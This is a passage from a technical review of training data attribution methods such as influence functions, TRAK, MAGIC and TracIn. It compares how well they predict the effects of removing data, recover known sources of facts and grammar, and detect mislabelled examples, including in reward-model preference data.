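Replacing both the Hessian and the matrix that links the activations of the reference and training examples with the identity matrix simplifies the score to the training example's loss gradient along $v$. The projection difference approximates this by measuring how much further along $v$ the activation for the training response lies than the activation for the response the model would have given itself. Leaving out the model's own response gives the vector filter, $v^\top a(z)$, where $a(z)$ is the activation for the training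 example. The vector filter took 57 seconds for 1,000 examples, compared with 1,161 seconds for influence functions.

With the last simplification, the vector filter gives a sycophantic training example a high score even if the model is already sycophantic and training on the example would hardly change it. The projection difference for that example would be close to zero.

| Method | What it estimates | What it needs | What it ignores |
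|---|---|---|---|
| Influence functions with EK-FAC | Effect of a slight change in weight on a model held near its final state | Curvature factors for each layer; training gradients computed again for new reference examples | Links between layers; the course of training |
| LoGra, TrackStar | The same effect from compressed gradients; TrackStar gives only a relative score | One compressed gradient per training example | Whatever the compression loses; for TrackStar, gradient length |
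| Gradient similarity | Whether two examples push the final model the same way | One gradient per example, usually compressed | Curvature; earlier stages of training |
| TracIn | How much the reference loss fell when training used the example | Several checkpoints and gradients at each | How later steps change the effect of earlier ones |
| SGD-influence, AdamW-influence | Effect of leaving the example out of one update | A record of the training run | Bends in the effect of each step; for SGD-influence, the workings of AdamW |
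| MAGIC | Exact effect of a slight change in weight on one particular run | A repeatable, smooth run and one replay per measurement | Bends in the effect of larger changes |
| Datamodels | Average effect within random subsets of one size | Many retrained models | Interactions between examples |
| TRAK | An approximation to the datamodel's predictions | Several models and compressed gradients for each | Behaviour that the linear approximation misses |
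| Data Shapley | Average contribution over subsets of all sizes | Models trained on a large sample of subsets | Which subset size matters for the decision at hand |
| AirRep | Ranking of subsets by their effect on a reference example | Thousands of small fine-tuning runs, then one short vector per example | Differences between the model it learned from and the one in use |
| Vector filter | How strongly an example expresses a trait | A direction for the trait and one activation per example | What the model would do without the example |

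## How well do the scores predict what happens when data are removed?

The direct way to check influence scores is to remove training examples, retrain the model and compare the outcome with the prediction. The effect of a single example is often too small to distinguish from the randomness of training, so researchers usually remove many examples at once, chosen at random.

### The linear datamodelling score

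The standard test of this kind is the linear datamodelling score. For each test example, Ilyas and Engstrom compute it like this:

1. Decide what share of the training data to remove, such as 1%, and draw many random subsets of that size.
2. For each subset, train a model on everything else and record its loss on the test example.
3. Predict the same loss from the influence scores, by adding up the estimated effects of all the examples in the subset.
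4. Rank the subsets by actual loss and by predicted loss, and calculate the correlation between the two rankings.

In symbols,

$$\mathrm{LDS}=\rho\left(\left[\hat f(S_j)\right]_{j=1}^{m},\ \left[f(S_j)\right]_{j=1}^{m}\right),$$

where $S_1,\dots,S_m$ are the removed subsets, $f(S_j)$ is the actual loss without $S_j$, $\hat f(S_j)$ is the predicted loss and $\rho$ is Spearman's rank correlation. The result is 1 if the rankings agree completely and about 0 if they are unrelated. Researchers repeat this for many test examples and report the average.

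The four-number model has only six pairs to remove, so we can do the whole test by hand. We measure the model's prediction, which is 5 with all the data.

| Numbers removed | True change in prediction | Estimated change |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | +2.5 | +1.25 |
| 2 and 4 | +2 | +1 |
| 3 and 4 | +1.5 | +0.75 |
| 2 and 11 | −1.5 | −0.75 |
| 3 and 11 | −2 | −1 |
| 4 and 11 | −2.5 | −1.25 |

Every estimate is half the true change, but they are in the right order, so the linear datamodelling score is 1. If we measure the loss on a reference value of 3 instead, the score drops to 0.90. Removing the 4 and the 11 lowers the prediction to 2.5, below the reference value, so the loss starts to rise again while the estimate keeps falling.

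The correlation over random subsets also indicates how accurate the individual scores are. Chen and colleagues show that it roughly equals the correlation between the estimated and exact scores of single examples if the effects of the removed examples simply add up. A linear datamodelling score of 0.25 therefore implies that the estimated influence scores only loosely match the exact ones. But the correlation is measured over all the scores, so it may not show how accurate the top ones are, which is what matters to somebody deleting the ten highest-scoring examples.

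### The fragility debate

Koh and Liang compared their estimates with retraining for a network of about 2,600 parameters, and the estimates held up. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, were pessimistic about whether such estimates would hold up for other networks. They began with small networks trained on Iris, a dataset of flower measurements, because they could compute the exact Hessian for these networks. They took the test flower with the highest loss, estimated how removing each of the most influential training flowers would change its loss, and compared each estimate with the change after further training without that flower.

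When Basu and colleagues trained the network on Iris with weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, the rank correlation was 0.97, compared with 0.51 without it. Widening the network from 8 units to 50 lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding layers also lowered it. Approximating the inverse Hessian, as one must in a large network, made the results only slightly worse. They therefore mostly blamed the straight-line approximation, which gets worse as the loss curves more sharply, and they found sharper curvature in deeper networks. The Iris figures come from one test flower and at most 25 training flowers, so the exact values don't mean much. On ImageNet, they had a different problem because the retraining results were themselves noisy.

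Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, came to a different diagnosis. They split the gap between the estimate and retraining into five parts:

- **Starting point.** Retraining from a new start can end at a different solution, while the influence function describes the surroundings of the existing one.
- **Damping.** It penalises moving far from the trained parameters, which retraining doesn't do.
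- **Unfinished training.** If the developer stopped early, further training changes the model whether or not an example is missing.
- **Linearisation.** The formula replaces a curve with a straight line.
- **Solver error.** The computation of the inverse Hessian is inexact.

The first three parts accounted for most of the gap on every task tested, including image classification and language modelling. For most networks, linearisation and solver error were at least ten times smaller.

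The four-number model shows why unfinished training matters. If training stops when the prediction has reached 4, and then resumes without the 3 until the model converges, the prediction rises by 1.67 to 5.67. But it would have risen by 1 even with the 3 still in the data. Bae and colleagues consider the effect of this extra training a nuisance, and say that an influence function is arguably more useful than retraining when it leaves that effect out.

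As the last section explained, the damped formula approximates a small adjustment of the existing model. Bae and colleagues call the exact result of this adjustment the proximal Bregman response function. For the removal of $z$, it consists of the parameters $\theta$ that minimise

$$\frac1n\sum_i D\left(h_\theta(x_i),h_{\hat\theta}(x_i)\right)-\frac1n L(z,\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\hat\theta\rVert^2.$$

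Here $h_\theta(x_i)$ is the model's output for the training input $x_i$, $\hat\theta$ stands for the final parameters even if training was unfinished, and $D$ measures how far an output has moved. The first term penalizes changing the outputs, the second cancels the weight of $z$, and the third penalizes moving the parameters. In the four-number model without damping, the minimum after removing the 11 is at 3, the same answer as retraining. In neural networks, the response function and retraining can give very different results, and the influence function is then much closer to the response function.

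This is a good defence of the computation. According to Bae and colleagues, the response function is still useful for finding influential or mislabelled examples. But a hospital that has to delete a patient's record needs the model it would have had without that record, and the response function doesn't provide it. The debate also left the field with two ways to test influence estimates, by comparing them with the response function or with retraining. *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026), a study of group influence, uses the response function, so a good result there is no evidence of a high linear datamodelling score.

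### One model or the average model

Even perfect scores could fail the retraining test, because training is random. Ilyas and Engstrom split the expected squared error of a prediction into two terms:

$$\mathbb E\left[(\hat f(S)-f(S))^2\right]=\left(\hat f(S)-\mathbb E[f(S)]\right)^2+\mathrm{Var}\left[f(S)\right].$$

The averages are taken over random starting points and data orders. A better attribution method can reduce the first term, but the second term is the variation among models trained on the same data, which no method can predict from the data.

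Suppose removing a subset raises the loss by 0.01 on average, but the losses of individual retrained models vary by about 0.05 around their average. The effect would be too small to detect from a single retrained model. Averaging the losses of 100 retrained models would reduce the variation to about 0.005, but testing 100 subsets this way would take 10,000 training runs.

Ilyas and Engstrom instead reduce the variance to zero by fixing the random starting point and the order of the data. The scores are then meant to predict how this particular model would have turned out without the examples, rather than how new models would turn out on average.

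An investigator who wants to know why a deployed model gives a certain answer cares about predictions for that model, while a team about to train a new model from a new random start cares about the average over random starts. Accurate predictions for single models can be averaged over several starts, but a prediction of the average can't be turned back into a prediction for one model.

With the starting point and data order fixed, MAGIC predicted the effects of removing data almost perfectly. The correlation of 0.96 from the last section is its linear datamodelling score on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The earlier methods, TRAK and EK-FAC, scored about 0.25 on the same test. Ilyas and Engstrom also fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a language model with 2 billion parameters, on example instructions and responses, and predicted its loss on exam questions. MAGIC scored 0.97, while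 the earlier methods did no better than guessing. This run used LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of all the parameters.

MAGIC also predicted the size of the losses correctly, which the score doesn't measure. The predictions from TRAK and EK-FAC weren't of the right order of magnitude, so Ilyas and Engstrom had to rescale them to fit on the same plot. TRAK averages over several models and therefore predicts how the average model behaves. This difference in target may explain part of MAGIC's lead, but it can hardly explain all of it.

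The results hold for small random removals. MAGIC's score fell as the removed share rose towards 20%, because the method approximates a curve with a straight line, which fits less well further from the starting point. The Gemma test covered only fine-tuning, so it doesn't show whether the method would work as well for pretraining on trillions of words.

### Learning rate and length of the run

The tests of AdamW-influence give some idea of how much can go wrong in less favourable conditions. Deng and colleagues used a different kind of removal, leaving one example out of one training step and then continuing with the same batches to the end of the run. They ranked the examples by actual effect and by estimated effect. The table gives the rank correlations, with the learning rates in brackets.

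| Model and training data | Highest learning rate | Middle | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small fully connected network, handwritten digits | 0.21 (0.001) | 0.29 (0.0001) | 0.79 (0.00001) |
| Small convolutional network, handwritten digits | 0.09 (0.001) | 0.51 (0.0001) | 0.79 (0.00001) |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.73 (0.0001) | 0.83 (0.00005) | 0.84 (0.00001) |
| Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters, instructions | 0.28 (0.000006) | 0.34 (0.000002) | 0.67 (0.0000005) |

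AdamW-influence predicted the effects of removing data better than SGD-influence in every case, but its predictions were still poor at high learning rates. Developers choose the learning rate to get a good model, so they can't simply lower it to get better scores.

The number of steps left in the run also matters. In both digit networks, AdamW-influence ranked the examples in a batch almost perfectly when only a few steps remained, even at the highest learning rate. It did much worse for batches from early in training. If the same holds for language models, text from the beginning of a long pretraining run will be the hardest to score.

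A formula derived by Deng and colleagues shows which estimates are likely to be unreliable, without any retraining. It predicts the size of the error in each example's estimate, mostly from quantities that AdamW-influence already computes. In the digit networks, the rank correlation between predicted and actual error sizes was between 0.83 and 0.89.

These figures aren't directly comparable with MAGIC's, because Ilyas and Engstrom removed hundreds of examples from the whole run rather than one example from a single step. They also chose smooth training recipes, which probably explains part of the difference.

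### When examples overlap

All the group predictions so far add up the members' scores. This fails for the two documents from the last section that contain the same fact. Each has a leave-one-out effect of zero, so the predicted effect of removing both is also zero, but removing both loses the fact.

Such a failure would barely lower the linear datamodelling score, because a random 1% of the data includes both copies only about once in 10,000 draws. A method can therefore score close to 1 and still be useless for deleting every copy of something.

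When the overlap is less extreme, the estimates are too low. If a second 11 is added to the four-number data, removing both 11s lowers the prediction by 3.2. The influence function estimates 0.96 for each 11, or 1.92 together. The leverage correction raises each estimate to 1.2, which is correct for removing one 11, but the sum is still only 2.4. A Newton step for the whole group also accounts for the curvature lost when both 11s are removed together. It divides 1.92 by 3/5, the fraction of the curvature that remains, which gives 3.2.

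Rubinstein and Hopkins compared all three calculations in logistic regressions on image, email and audio data. They removed between 0.1% and 5% of the training examples, sometimes at random and sometimes as clusters of similar examples. The plain influence function typically underestimated the effect of removal. The sum of the corrected estimates was close to the actual effect in nearly every case, and agreed with the Newton step. This is encouraging because the Newton step requires a new matrix inversion for every group, while the corrected estimates only have to be added up.

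Their theorem suggests that this would stop working when many examples are removed or when the removed examples are copies of each other. It bounds the difference between the sum and the Newton step, but the bound grows with the square of the number of removed examples. The bound is also tight only if different examples push the parameters in nearly unrelated directions, whereas copies push them in exactly the same direction.

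Overlap also makes it hard to find the group whose removal would have the largest effect. A dataset of 50,000 examples contains about 1.25 billion pairs, which is too many to try. If a group's effect is the sum of its members' effects, one can take the examples with the highest individual scores, and Rubinstein and Hopkins count this as a main advantage of additive methods. Choosing the highest scores always works in the four-number model, because the numbers all have the same leverage.

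Ranking documents by leave-one-out score fails when an answer depends on two copies of the same document, because removing either copy leaves the other in place. If the answer also depends very slightly on a third document, that document ranks first, and the copies score the same as every irrelevant document in the corpus. One could remove the top example, recompute the scores and repeat. The second copy would become important once the first was gone, but the scores give no reason to remove the first. Sindlinger and colleagues warn that leave-one-out effects tend to miss the effects of groups, citing a 2024 paper by Hu and colleagues on selecting the most influential subset.

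Removing duplicates before scoring handles the simplest cases. Sindlinger and colleagues did this for one of their corpora by keeping only the first occurrence of each sentence, but exact matching doesn't remove paraphrases.

### Recovering a known source

Someone who looks into a model's answer may not need to predict a loss at all, and may only want to find the text that taught the model to give it. To test this, one has to know in advance which text that was. Sindlinger and colleagues arranged it by filtering the training corpus:

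1. Choose a property, such as a grammatical construction, and take all the sentences that have it out of the corpus.
2. Train one model on the full corpus and another on what is left.
3. Keep only the test items that the full model gets right and the filtered model gets wrong.
4. Score the full model's training sentences for each of these items, and count how many of the top ten have the property. This share is the precision.

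The items come in pairs, such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself". Sindlinger and colleagues subtracted a training sentence's score for the wrong version from its score for the right one, which largely cancels out whatever the two versions have in common. They trained their largest models on about 5 billion tokens (words and word pieces) and scored a sample of about 5 million sentences.

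They compared the influence methods with BM25, a standard form of keyword search. BM25 doesn't use the model. It ranks sentences by the words they share with the query and gives more weight to rare words. The table shows the results for the largest model trained on Common Corpus, a collection of freely usable texts.

| Correct and incorrect example | Accuracy of full and filtered model | K-FAC | TrackStar | Gradient similarity | BM25 |
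|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| There are few cars / There are all cars | 98% and 91% | 86% | 78% | 77% | Below K-FAC |
| I'm not playing anymore / I'm playing anymore | 86% and 54% | 51% | 45% | 35% | Below K-FAC |
| Which girls ran? / Which ran girls? | 59% and 45% | 50% | 15% | 37% | Level with K-FAC |
| The boy hurt himself / The boy hurt herself | 75% and 50% | 30% | 20% | 12% | 100% |

K-FAC was the best influence method for all four constructions, but how well it worked varied greatly between them. The "anymore" row is based on only 33 test items. The precision in the "Which girls ran?" row is rough because the filter was unreliable. When Sindlinger and colleagues checked 100 sentences by hand, only 62% of those it picked out had the construction.

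BM25 was bound to get a perfect result for "himself". The two test sentences differ in a single word, so after the subtraction BM25 just searches for sentences that contain "himself". The filter also identified this construction by looking for such words, so it counted every sentence BM25 found as correct.

The other examples K-FAC selected for "himself" were often related to the construction. A sentence like "the boy hurt his knee" also links a pronoun to an earlier noun, and a model may well learn from it which pronoun to use. If so, precision is low partly because the definition of a correct answer is narrow.

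### Finding the source of a fact

For facts, Sindlinger and colleagues used statements such as "Warsaw is the capital of Poland". They counted a fact as learned if the model ranked the right answer first in three different wordings. Besides the Common Corpus model, they trained one on Wikipedia. The best influence method reached a precision of 35% on Common Corpus and 26% on Wikipedia. Random selection would have found almost nothing, since the sentences they filtered out for all the facts together made up only about 1% of either corpus.

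BM25 did worse than the influence methods on facts, largely because of the subtraction. Subtracting the BM25 score for "Paris is in Germany" from the score for "Paris is in France" leaves only the word "France", so any sentence about France ranks as high as one that also mentions Paris. When Sindlinger and colleagues ranked the sentences by the correct statement alone, BM25 improved a lot. This test is more realistic, because people investigating a model's answer don't usually have a matching wrong answer to subtract. Without the subtraction, the influence methods did about as well on facts as before, but much worse on "himself" and "anymore".

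Chang and colleagues found in 2024 that BM25, a keyword search method, was better than TrackStar at retrieving sentences that state a given fact. Keyword search is therefore the obvious first choice for someone who only wants those sentences. The reason to use influence methods has to be that they find text that affected the answer without stating it.

There is some evidence that such text matters. Sindlinger and colleagues removed every sentence they could find that mentioned both the subject and the answer of a testable fact. The model trained on the filtered text still got 398 of the 659 facts that the full Wikipedia model had learned right. The filter may have missed some sentences with unusual spellings or names, and a model can also guess from related facts.

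The precision figures cover only the other 261 facts, and may be too low even for those. For names with fewer than 30,000 mentions, the filter also removed sentences that contained only one of a fact's two names, but only sentences with both names counted as hits. In the Wikipedia model, 66% of K-FAC's top ten sentences mentioned just one of the names. Some of these may have been among the removed sentences that affected the result, and would still have counted as misses.

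Others look like artefacts of the scoring. About 22% of the top sentences had no finite verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues normalised all gradients to the same length, and they suspect this gives a single name too much weight in a very short text. The normalisation also means their test doesn't measure how much the model would change without the top-ranked sentences.

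Sindlinger and colleagues used models with at most 356 million parameters and one random seed for each corpus size. But facts don't seem easy to trace in larger models. The paper cites a 2025 study in which Ruis and colleagues used EK-FAC on models with 7 and 35 billion parameters. Documents supporting the fact being traced were among the 500 highest-scoring ones in only 30% to 55% of cases.

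## Can influence scores find mislabelled examples?

Influence scores that predict retraining poorly can still be good at finding wrong labels, since only their order matters here. Researchers usually test this by planting the errors themselves:

1. Take a dataset with mostly correct labels and change a known share of them, such as 10% or 20%.
2. Train a model on the altered data.
3. Compute the self-influence of every training example and sort the examples from highest to lowest.
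4. Count how many of the changed labels an inspector would find by checking the top 10% of the list, the top 20%, and so on.

An inspector who checks examples in random order finds 20% of the errors in the first 20% of the data. Some papers report the AUC instead, which is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong label scores higher than a randomly chosen correct one. The AUC is 0.5 for a random order and 1 for a perfect one.

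### Why wrong labels score high

A mislabelled example tends to have high self-influence because the rest of the data gives its label little support. Suppose a dataset of $n$ images contains groups of identical handwritten digits, each labelled either 7 or 1. The model has one parameter per group, and after training it gives each label a probability equal to that label's share of the group. For an example whose label has probability $q$ in a group of $m$ images, the gradient has size $1-q$ and the Hessian entry is $\frac mn q(1-q)$. The self-influence divided by $n$, which estimates the leave-one-out effect, is therefore

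$$\frac{s(z,z)}{n}=\frac{(1-q)^2}{m\,q(1-q)}=\frac{1-q}{mq}.$$

The denominator $mq$ is the number of images in the group that share the example's label.

| Group | Example | Loss | Squared gradient | Self-influence divided by $n$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine 7s and one 1 | The 1 | 2.30 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Nine 7s and one 1 | Any 7 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Five 7s and five 1s | Any | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
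| One 7 and one 1 | Either | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

The lone 1 among nine 7s is probably an error, and its self-influence is 81 times that of each 7. But it also has the highest loss, so an inspector could have found it from the loss alone.

Self-influence and loss differ for the other groups. When ten identical images are split evenly between two labels, the image is ambiguous, and George, Nodet and colleagues (2024) argue in *Mislabeled examples detection viewed as probing machine learning models* that none of these labels should count as wrong. When there are only two identical images, each with a different label, one label may be an error, or the data may contain too few images of this kind to tell. Self-influence ranks the pair well above the group of ten, while the loss is the same for both.

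The Hessian causes this difference. Without it, self-influence is the squared size of the gradient, as *The Mirrored Influence Hypothesis* (2024) notes for gradient-based methods. In the table, the squared gradient ranks the examples in the same order as the loss. In a real network, the gradient also depends on the inputs to each layer, so the two orders can differ somewhat.

### Ranking by harm to a reference set

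If some examples have trusted labels, we can rank the training examples by how much they raise the loss on the trusted ones. A mislabelled example then ranks high only if it makes the model worse on those trusted examples. This can avoid flagging rare but correct examples, such as a genuine 11 in the four-number data, but it can also flag a correctly labelled example merely because it looks like another class.

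Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli (2026), in *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions*, tested this on errors confined to one class. They took images of 4s and 9s, relabelled 20% of the 9s as 4s, and averaged each training image's influence over the test images that the model got wrong. At one cut-off, this flagged almost 90% of the wrong labels and only 0.4% of the correct ones. They then changed 20% of the positive labels for pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) in a set of chest X-rays. The wrong labels again tended to score as more harmful, but their scores overlapped much more with those of the correct labels. For one misclassified X-ray, three of the ten most harmful training images had changed labels. Jørgensen and colleagues computed the Hessian only for the last layer of the X-ray model, which may partly explain the weaker result.

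The ranking may remain useful even when the gradients are compressed rather crudely. *Toward Efficient Influence Function* (2025) describes a test on five text-classification tasks with 20% of the labels flipped. Compressing the gradients with dropout worked about as well as random projection, and sometimes better.

### Tests with planted errors

Tan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Data Influence with Differential Approximation*, compared both rankings using a method called Diff-In. Leaving out an example $z$ changes each later training step a little. Diff-In estimates these changes at $K$ checkpoints and adds up their effects on the loss on a reference example $r$:

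$$-\frac{1}{nK}\sum_{t}t\,\eta_t^2\,\nabla L(r,\theta_t)^\top\left(H_B\,g_z+H_z\,g_B\right).$$

Here $g_z$ and $H_z$ are the gradient and Hessian of the loss on $z$, and $g_B$ and $H_B$ are those for a random batch. The product $H_Bg_z$ describes how the batch's gradient changes when the parameters move along the gradient of $z$, and $H_zg_B$ describes how the gradient of $z$ changes when they move along the batch's gradient. The method can estimate each product from the difference between two gradients, so it doesn't have to form or invert a Hessian.

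Tan and colleagues corrupted 20% of the labels in three image datasets and trained a network on each. They also replaced 20% of the answers in GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, with other numbers and fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on the altered data. The table gives the share of wrong labels among the top 20% of each ranking.

| Ranking | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | ImageNet | GSM8K |
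|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Plain loss | 29% | 21% | 20% | 28% |
| Influence functions | 42% | 21% | 19% | 67% |
| EK-FAC | 43% | 25% | 17% | 67% |
| TracIn | 80% | 76% | 46% | 78% |
| Diff-In, harm to a validation set | 84% | 88% | 47% | 86% |
| Diff-In, self-influence | 91% | 88% | 54% | 86% |

Because a fifth of the labels were wrong, each figure is both the share of all errors found and the share of checked examples that were wrong. Ranking by self-influence found more errors than ranking by harm to the validation set at every inspection rate, and it needs no trusted labels. But these errors were random, so the test could not show the advantage of using a validation set, which is finding errors that matter for a particular purpose.

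On ImageNet and Tiny-ImageNet, plain loss, influence functions and EK-FAC were all hardly better than chance, possibly for the same reason. A network that trains for long enough fits even wrong labels, and the mislabelled examples then have losses and gradients as small as those of correctly labelled ones. TracIn and Diff-In use several checkpoints, including some from before the network has learned the wrong labels. If this explanation is right, much of their advantage comes from the training history, and the loss at an early checkpoint might have found many of the same errors. The explanation doesn't account for the GSM8K result, where influence functions, without using the training history, found more than twice as many errors as plain loss.

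*Integrated Influence* (Yang, Gu and Sun, 2025) describes another way to handle labels that the model has fitted. For each training example, the method takes one gradient step that raises the example's loss and records the model's new prediction. It then moves the label gradually from this prediction to the one in the dataset, adding up the influence along the way. An example that the final model fits perfectly can therefore still get a high score. In tests on only 1,000 training images at a time, with 10% of the labels flipped, the gains over earlier methods were small. The AUC on handwritten digits was 0.885, compared with 0.869 for influence functions and 0.853 for TracIn. On small photographs it was 0.736, compared with 0.728 for TRAK.

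A larger gain came from giving different parts of the network different weights. Li, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution*, start from an existing method's ranking and treat the top examples as if they were truly influential. They then weight each group of parameters to make these examples stand out more from the rest, and repeat the process with the new ranking. To test the method, they corrupted 10% of the labels of 50,000 ImageNet photographs.

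| Network | Method | AUC without weights | AUC with weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | TracIn | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| ResNet-18 | TRAK | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| Vision transformer | TracIn | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Vision transformer | TRAK | 0.80 | 0.83 |

The type of network matters at least as much as the weighting. Unweighted TracIn was barely better than chance on ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network, although it does well in other tests. For instance, *f-INE* (2025) reports that TracIn found more errors than influence functions or TRAK on handwritten digits with 20% of the labels wrong. Neither Yang and colleagues nor Li and colleagues compared their scores with plain loss, so their results don't show whether an influence score is worth computing.

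### Cheaper detectors

Confident learning is another alternative to influence scores, besides plain loss. It trains models on part of the data and uses them to predict label probabilities for the rest. From these it estimates how many examples labelled as one class really belong to another, and flags about that many, starting with those whose given labels are least likely. The predictions for each example come from a model that wasn't trained on it, so the model can't have memorised its label.

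Other detectors track how the model handles each example during training. George and colleagues describe one that adds up an example's margin over the training run. The margin is how far the model's output for the given label exceeds its highest output for any other label. Another detector counts how often the model switches from getting an example wrong to getting it right. Both use the training history, as TracIn does, but don't need a gradient for each example, so they are fairer comparisons than the loss of a finished model.

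*An Empirical Study of Automated Mislabel Detection in Real World Vision Datasets* (Srikanth, Irvin and colleagues, 2023) compared TracIn self-influence with confident learning and two detectors that use CLIP, a model pretrained to match images with text. One, which takes the least compute, does no further training and flags an image if CLIP scores another class name as a better match than the image's label. The other trains a logistic regression on CLIP's representations and applies confident learning to the regression's predictions.

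They measured success by F1, which combines the share of flagged labels that are wrong with the share of wrong labels that are flagged. F1 depends heavily on how common errors are. Flagging every example gives an F1 of 0.75 if 60% of the labels are wrong but only 0.18 if 10% are, so the table includes that score as a baseline.

| Dataset and errors | Flag everything | TracIn | Confident learning | Logistic regression on CLIP | CLIP alone |
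|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 60% random | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.77 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| CIFAR-10, 30% swapped for one fixed class | 0.46 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| CIFAR-10, 10% plausible | 0.18 | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.63 |
| CIFAR-10, 17% human | 0.29 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| CIFAR-100, 60% random | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| CIFAR-100, 30% swapped for one fixed class | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.69 |
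| CIFAR-100, 10% plausible | 0.18 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.33 |
| CIFAR-100, 40% human | 0.57 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.78 |

TracIn beat confident learning in six of the eight settings, including both settings with human errors. It also beat the logistic regression on human errors, by 0.03 to 0.05. Srikanth and colleagues suspect that the logistic regression makes predictions similar to the human annotator's, in which case it would miss some of the annotator's mistakes.

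This is some evidence that self-influence can find errors that simpler detectors miss. But TracIn only produces a ranking, so Srikanth and colleagues took the cut-off from confident learning, and TracIn's results were substantially worse with other cut-offs. TracIn also took 10 hours on a graphics processor, compared with 2 for the logistic regression and 0.1 for CLIP alone. If a good pretrained model exists for the type of data, it makes sense to try that first and compute self-influence only if the remaining errors matter enough to justify the extra computing time. For unusual images, such as medical scans, a general-purpose model may help less.

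### Errors that people make

Random flips are an easy test because they produce errors like a frog labelled "lorry", whereas human annotators are more likely to confuse similar classes, such as alligators and crocodiles. The "plausible" errors in the table imitate these confusions by using the wrong class to which a trained model assigns the highest probability. Garima and colleagues tested TracIn on errors of this kind in 2020. On CIFAR-100, plausible errors reduced every detector's F1 to 0.62 or less, though the lower share of mislabelled examples accounts for part of the drop.

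Errors with a pattern are even harder to find, because each wrong label makes the model fit the others better. Suppose an annotator labels six of ten identical 7s as 1s. Each wrong label then has a self-influence of $0.067n$ and each correct label has $0.15n$, so the inspector would check the correct labels first. Plain loss and confident learning would also flag the correct labels before the wrong ones.

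Systematic labelling errors are common when companies label data with automatic rules. A rule that marks every message containing the word "free" as spam will mislabel all the harmless messages with that word in the same way. George and colleagues consider such errors more realistic than random noise and harder to handle. A reference set with independent labels could reveal them, because training on the mislabelled messages would raise the loss on correctly labelled ones.

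There is less evidence on errors that were in a dataset all along. Zhu and Cangelosi computed self-influence on the original MNIST, a widely used set of handwritten digits, and looked at the 20 highest-scoring images. They judged 16 to be mislabelled or ambiguous, such as one labelled 3 that looks more like an 8. This is encouraging for someone who wants to check a short list, but it doesn't show how many errors remained further down the ranking. They also didn't check whether the 20 images with the highest loss included as many mislabelled or ambiguous ones.

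Even the planted-error tests depend on the original labels being right. Jørgensen and colleagues used the CheXpert X-ray collection. According to Srikanth and colleagues, a program extracted its training labels from radiologists' written reports and made mistakes. Some of the X-rays that looked like false alarms may therefore have been mislabelled.

### Rare but correct examples

The inspector should also expect correct labels near the top of the list, as Feldman and Zhang found on ImageNet. George and colleagues warn that most detectors flag examples from small classes too often, because those classes are harder for models to predict. Removing these examples may harm the model most.

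They list several remedies from earlier research:

- **Ranking within each class.** This prevents a small class from filling the top of the list just because it is small.
- **Creating variants.** Altered copies of the training images give a rare but clear example more support, so it looks less suspicious. An ambiguous image stays ambiguous however many copies there are.
- **Combining two scores.** A second score that measures how unusual the input is can help to separate strange images from strange labels.
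- **Planting known errors.** If one gives some examples a wrong label on purpose, their scores indicate where to put the cut-off. This works only if the real errors behave like the planted ones.

None of these remedies can settle the case of two identical images with different labels. Somebody has to look at them or collect more data.

### Preference data for language models

Developers often train language models using a reward model, which gives higher scores to responses that people prefer. Its training data consist of pairs of responses, each with a label for the one an annotator chose. Annotators make mistakes, but they also disagree for good reasons, so it isn't always clear what counts as a wrong label. *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning* (Fein and Aranguiz-Dias, 2025) cites an estimate that 20% to 40% of such data is noisy.

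In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned a reward model with 1 billion parameters on about 8,500 pairs of short summaries. They estimated how each training pair affected the loss on 100 validation pairs, removed the most harmful pairs and retrained the model from the same starting point. Removing the worst 10% raised accuracy on new pairs by 1.5%, the best result for any share they tried. The gain was not statistically significant. With only 1,000 test pairs, an accuracy between 50% and 70% is uncertain by about 3 points either way.

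Gradient similarity did about as well as random removal at finding harmful pairs, and Fein and Aranguiz-Dias suggest that the Hessian matters for finding them. But they also found that gradient similarity and influence functions ranked largely the same pairs as worst. Removing similar sets of pairs should give similar results, so the difference between the methods may well be due to chance.

The design also made it difficult for the scores to find mislabelled pairs. To save computing time, Fein and Aranguiz-Dias left out the posts that the summaries were about, so the model couldn't tell whether a summary was accurate. An annotator's correct choice may then look like noise. The validation pairs presumably contained wrong labels too. Nobody checked the removed pairs by hand, so even if the small gain in accuracy is real, the experiment can't show whether the scores found annotation errors.

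### Checking, deleting or relabelling

A ranking that saves an inspector a lot of time can still be too inaccurate for automatic deletion. Suppose a dataset has 100,000 images, 20,000 of them wrongly labelled, and self-influence works as well as Diff-In did on ImageNet. The top 20,000 images would contain about 10,700 errors, more than twice as many as a random sample of that size. Deleting them all would remove about 9,300 correctly labelled images and leave the same number of wrong labels among the remaining 80,000, so the error rate would fall from 20% to about 12%.

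Whether that is worth it depends on which correct images are lost. George and colleagues note that losing some does little harm if enough similar ones remain, but a model can get worse on rare kinds of input. When Srikanth and colleagues removed the images flagged by the logistic regression on CLIP and retrained the classifier, accuracy rose at almost every error rate, and it rose most when 30% to 40% of the labels were wrong. On real datasets, including the chest X-rays, removal improved results for individual classes by up to 8% when the training set was small. These gains came from confident learning rather than influence scores, but they suggest that automatic deletion can be worthwhile if the detector is good enough.

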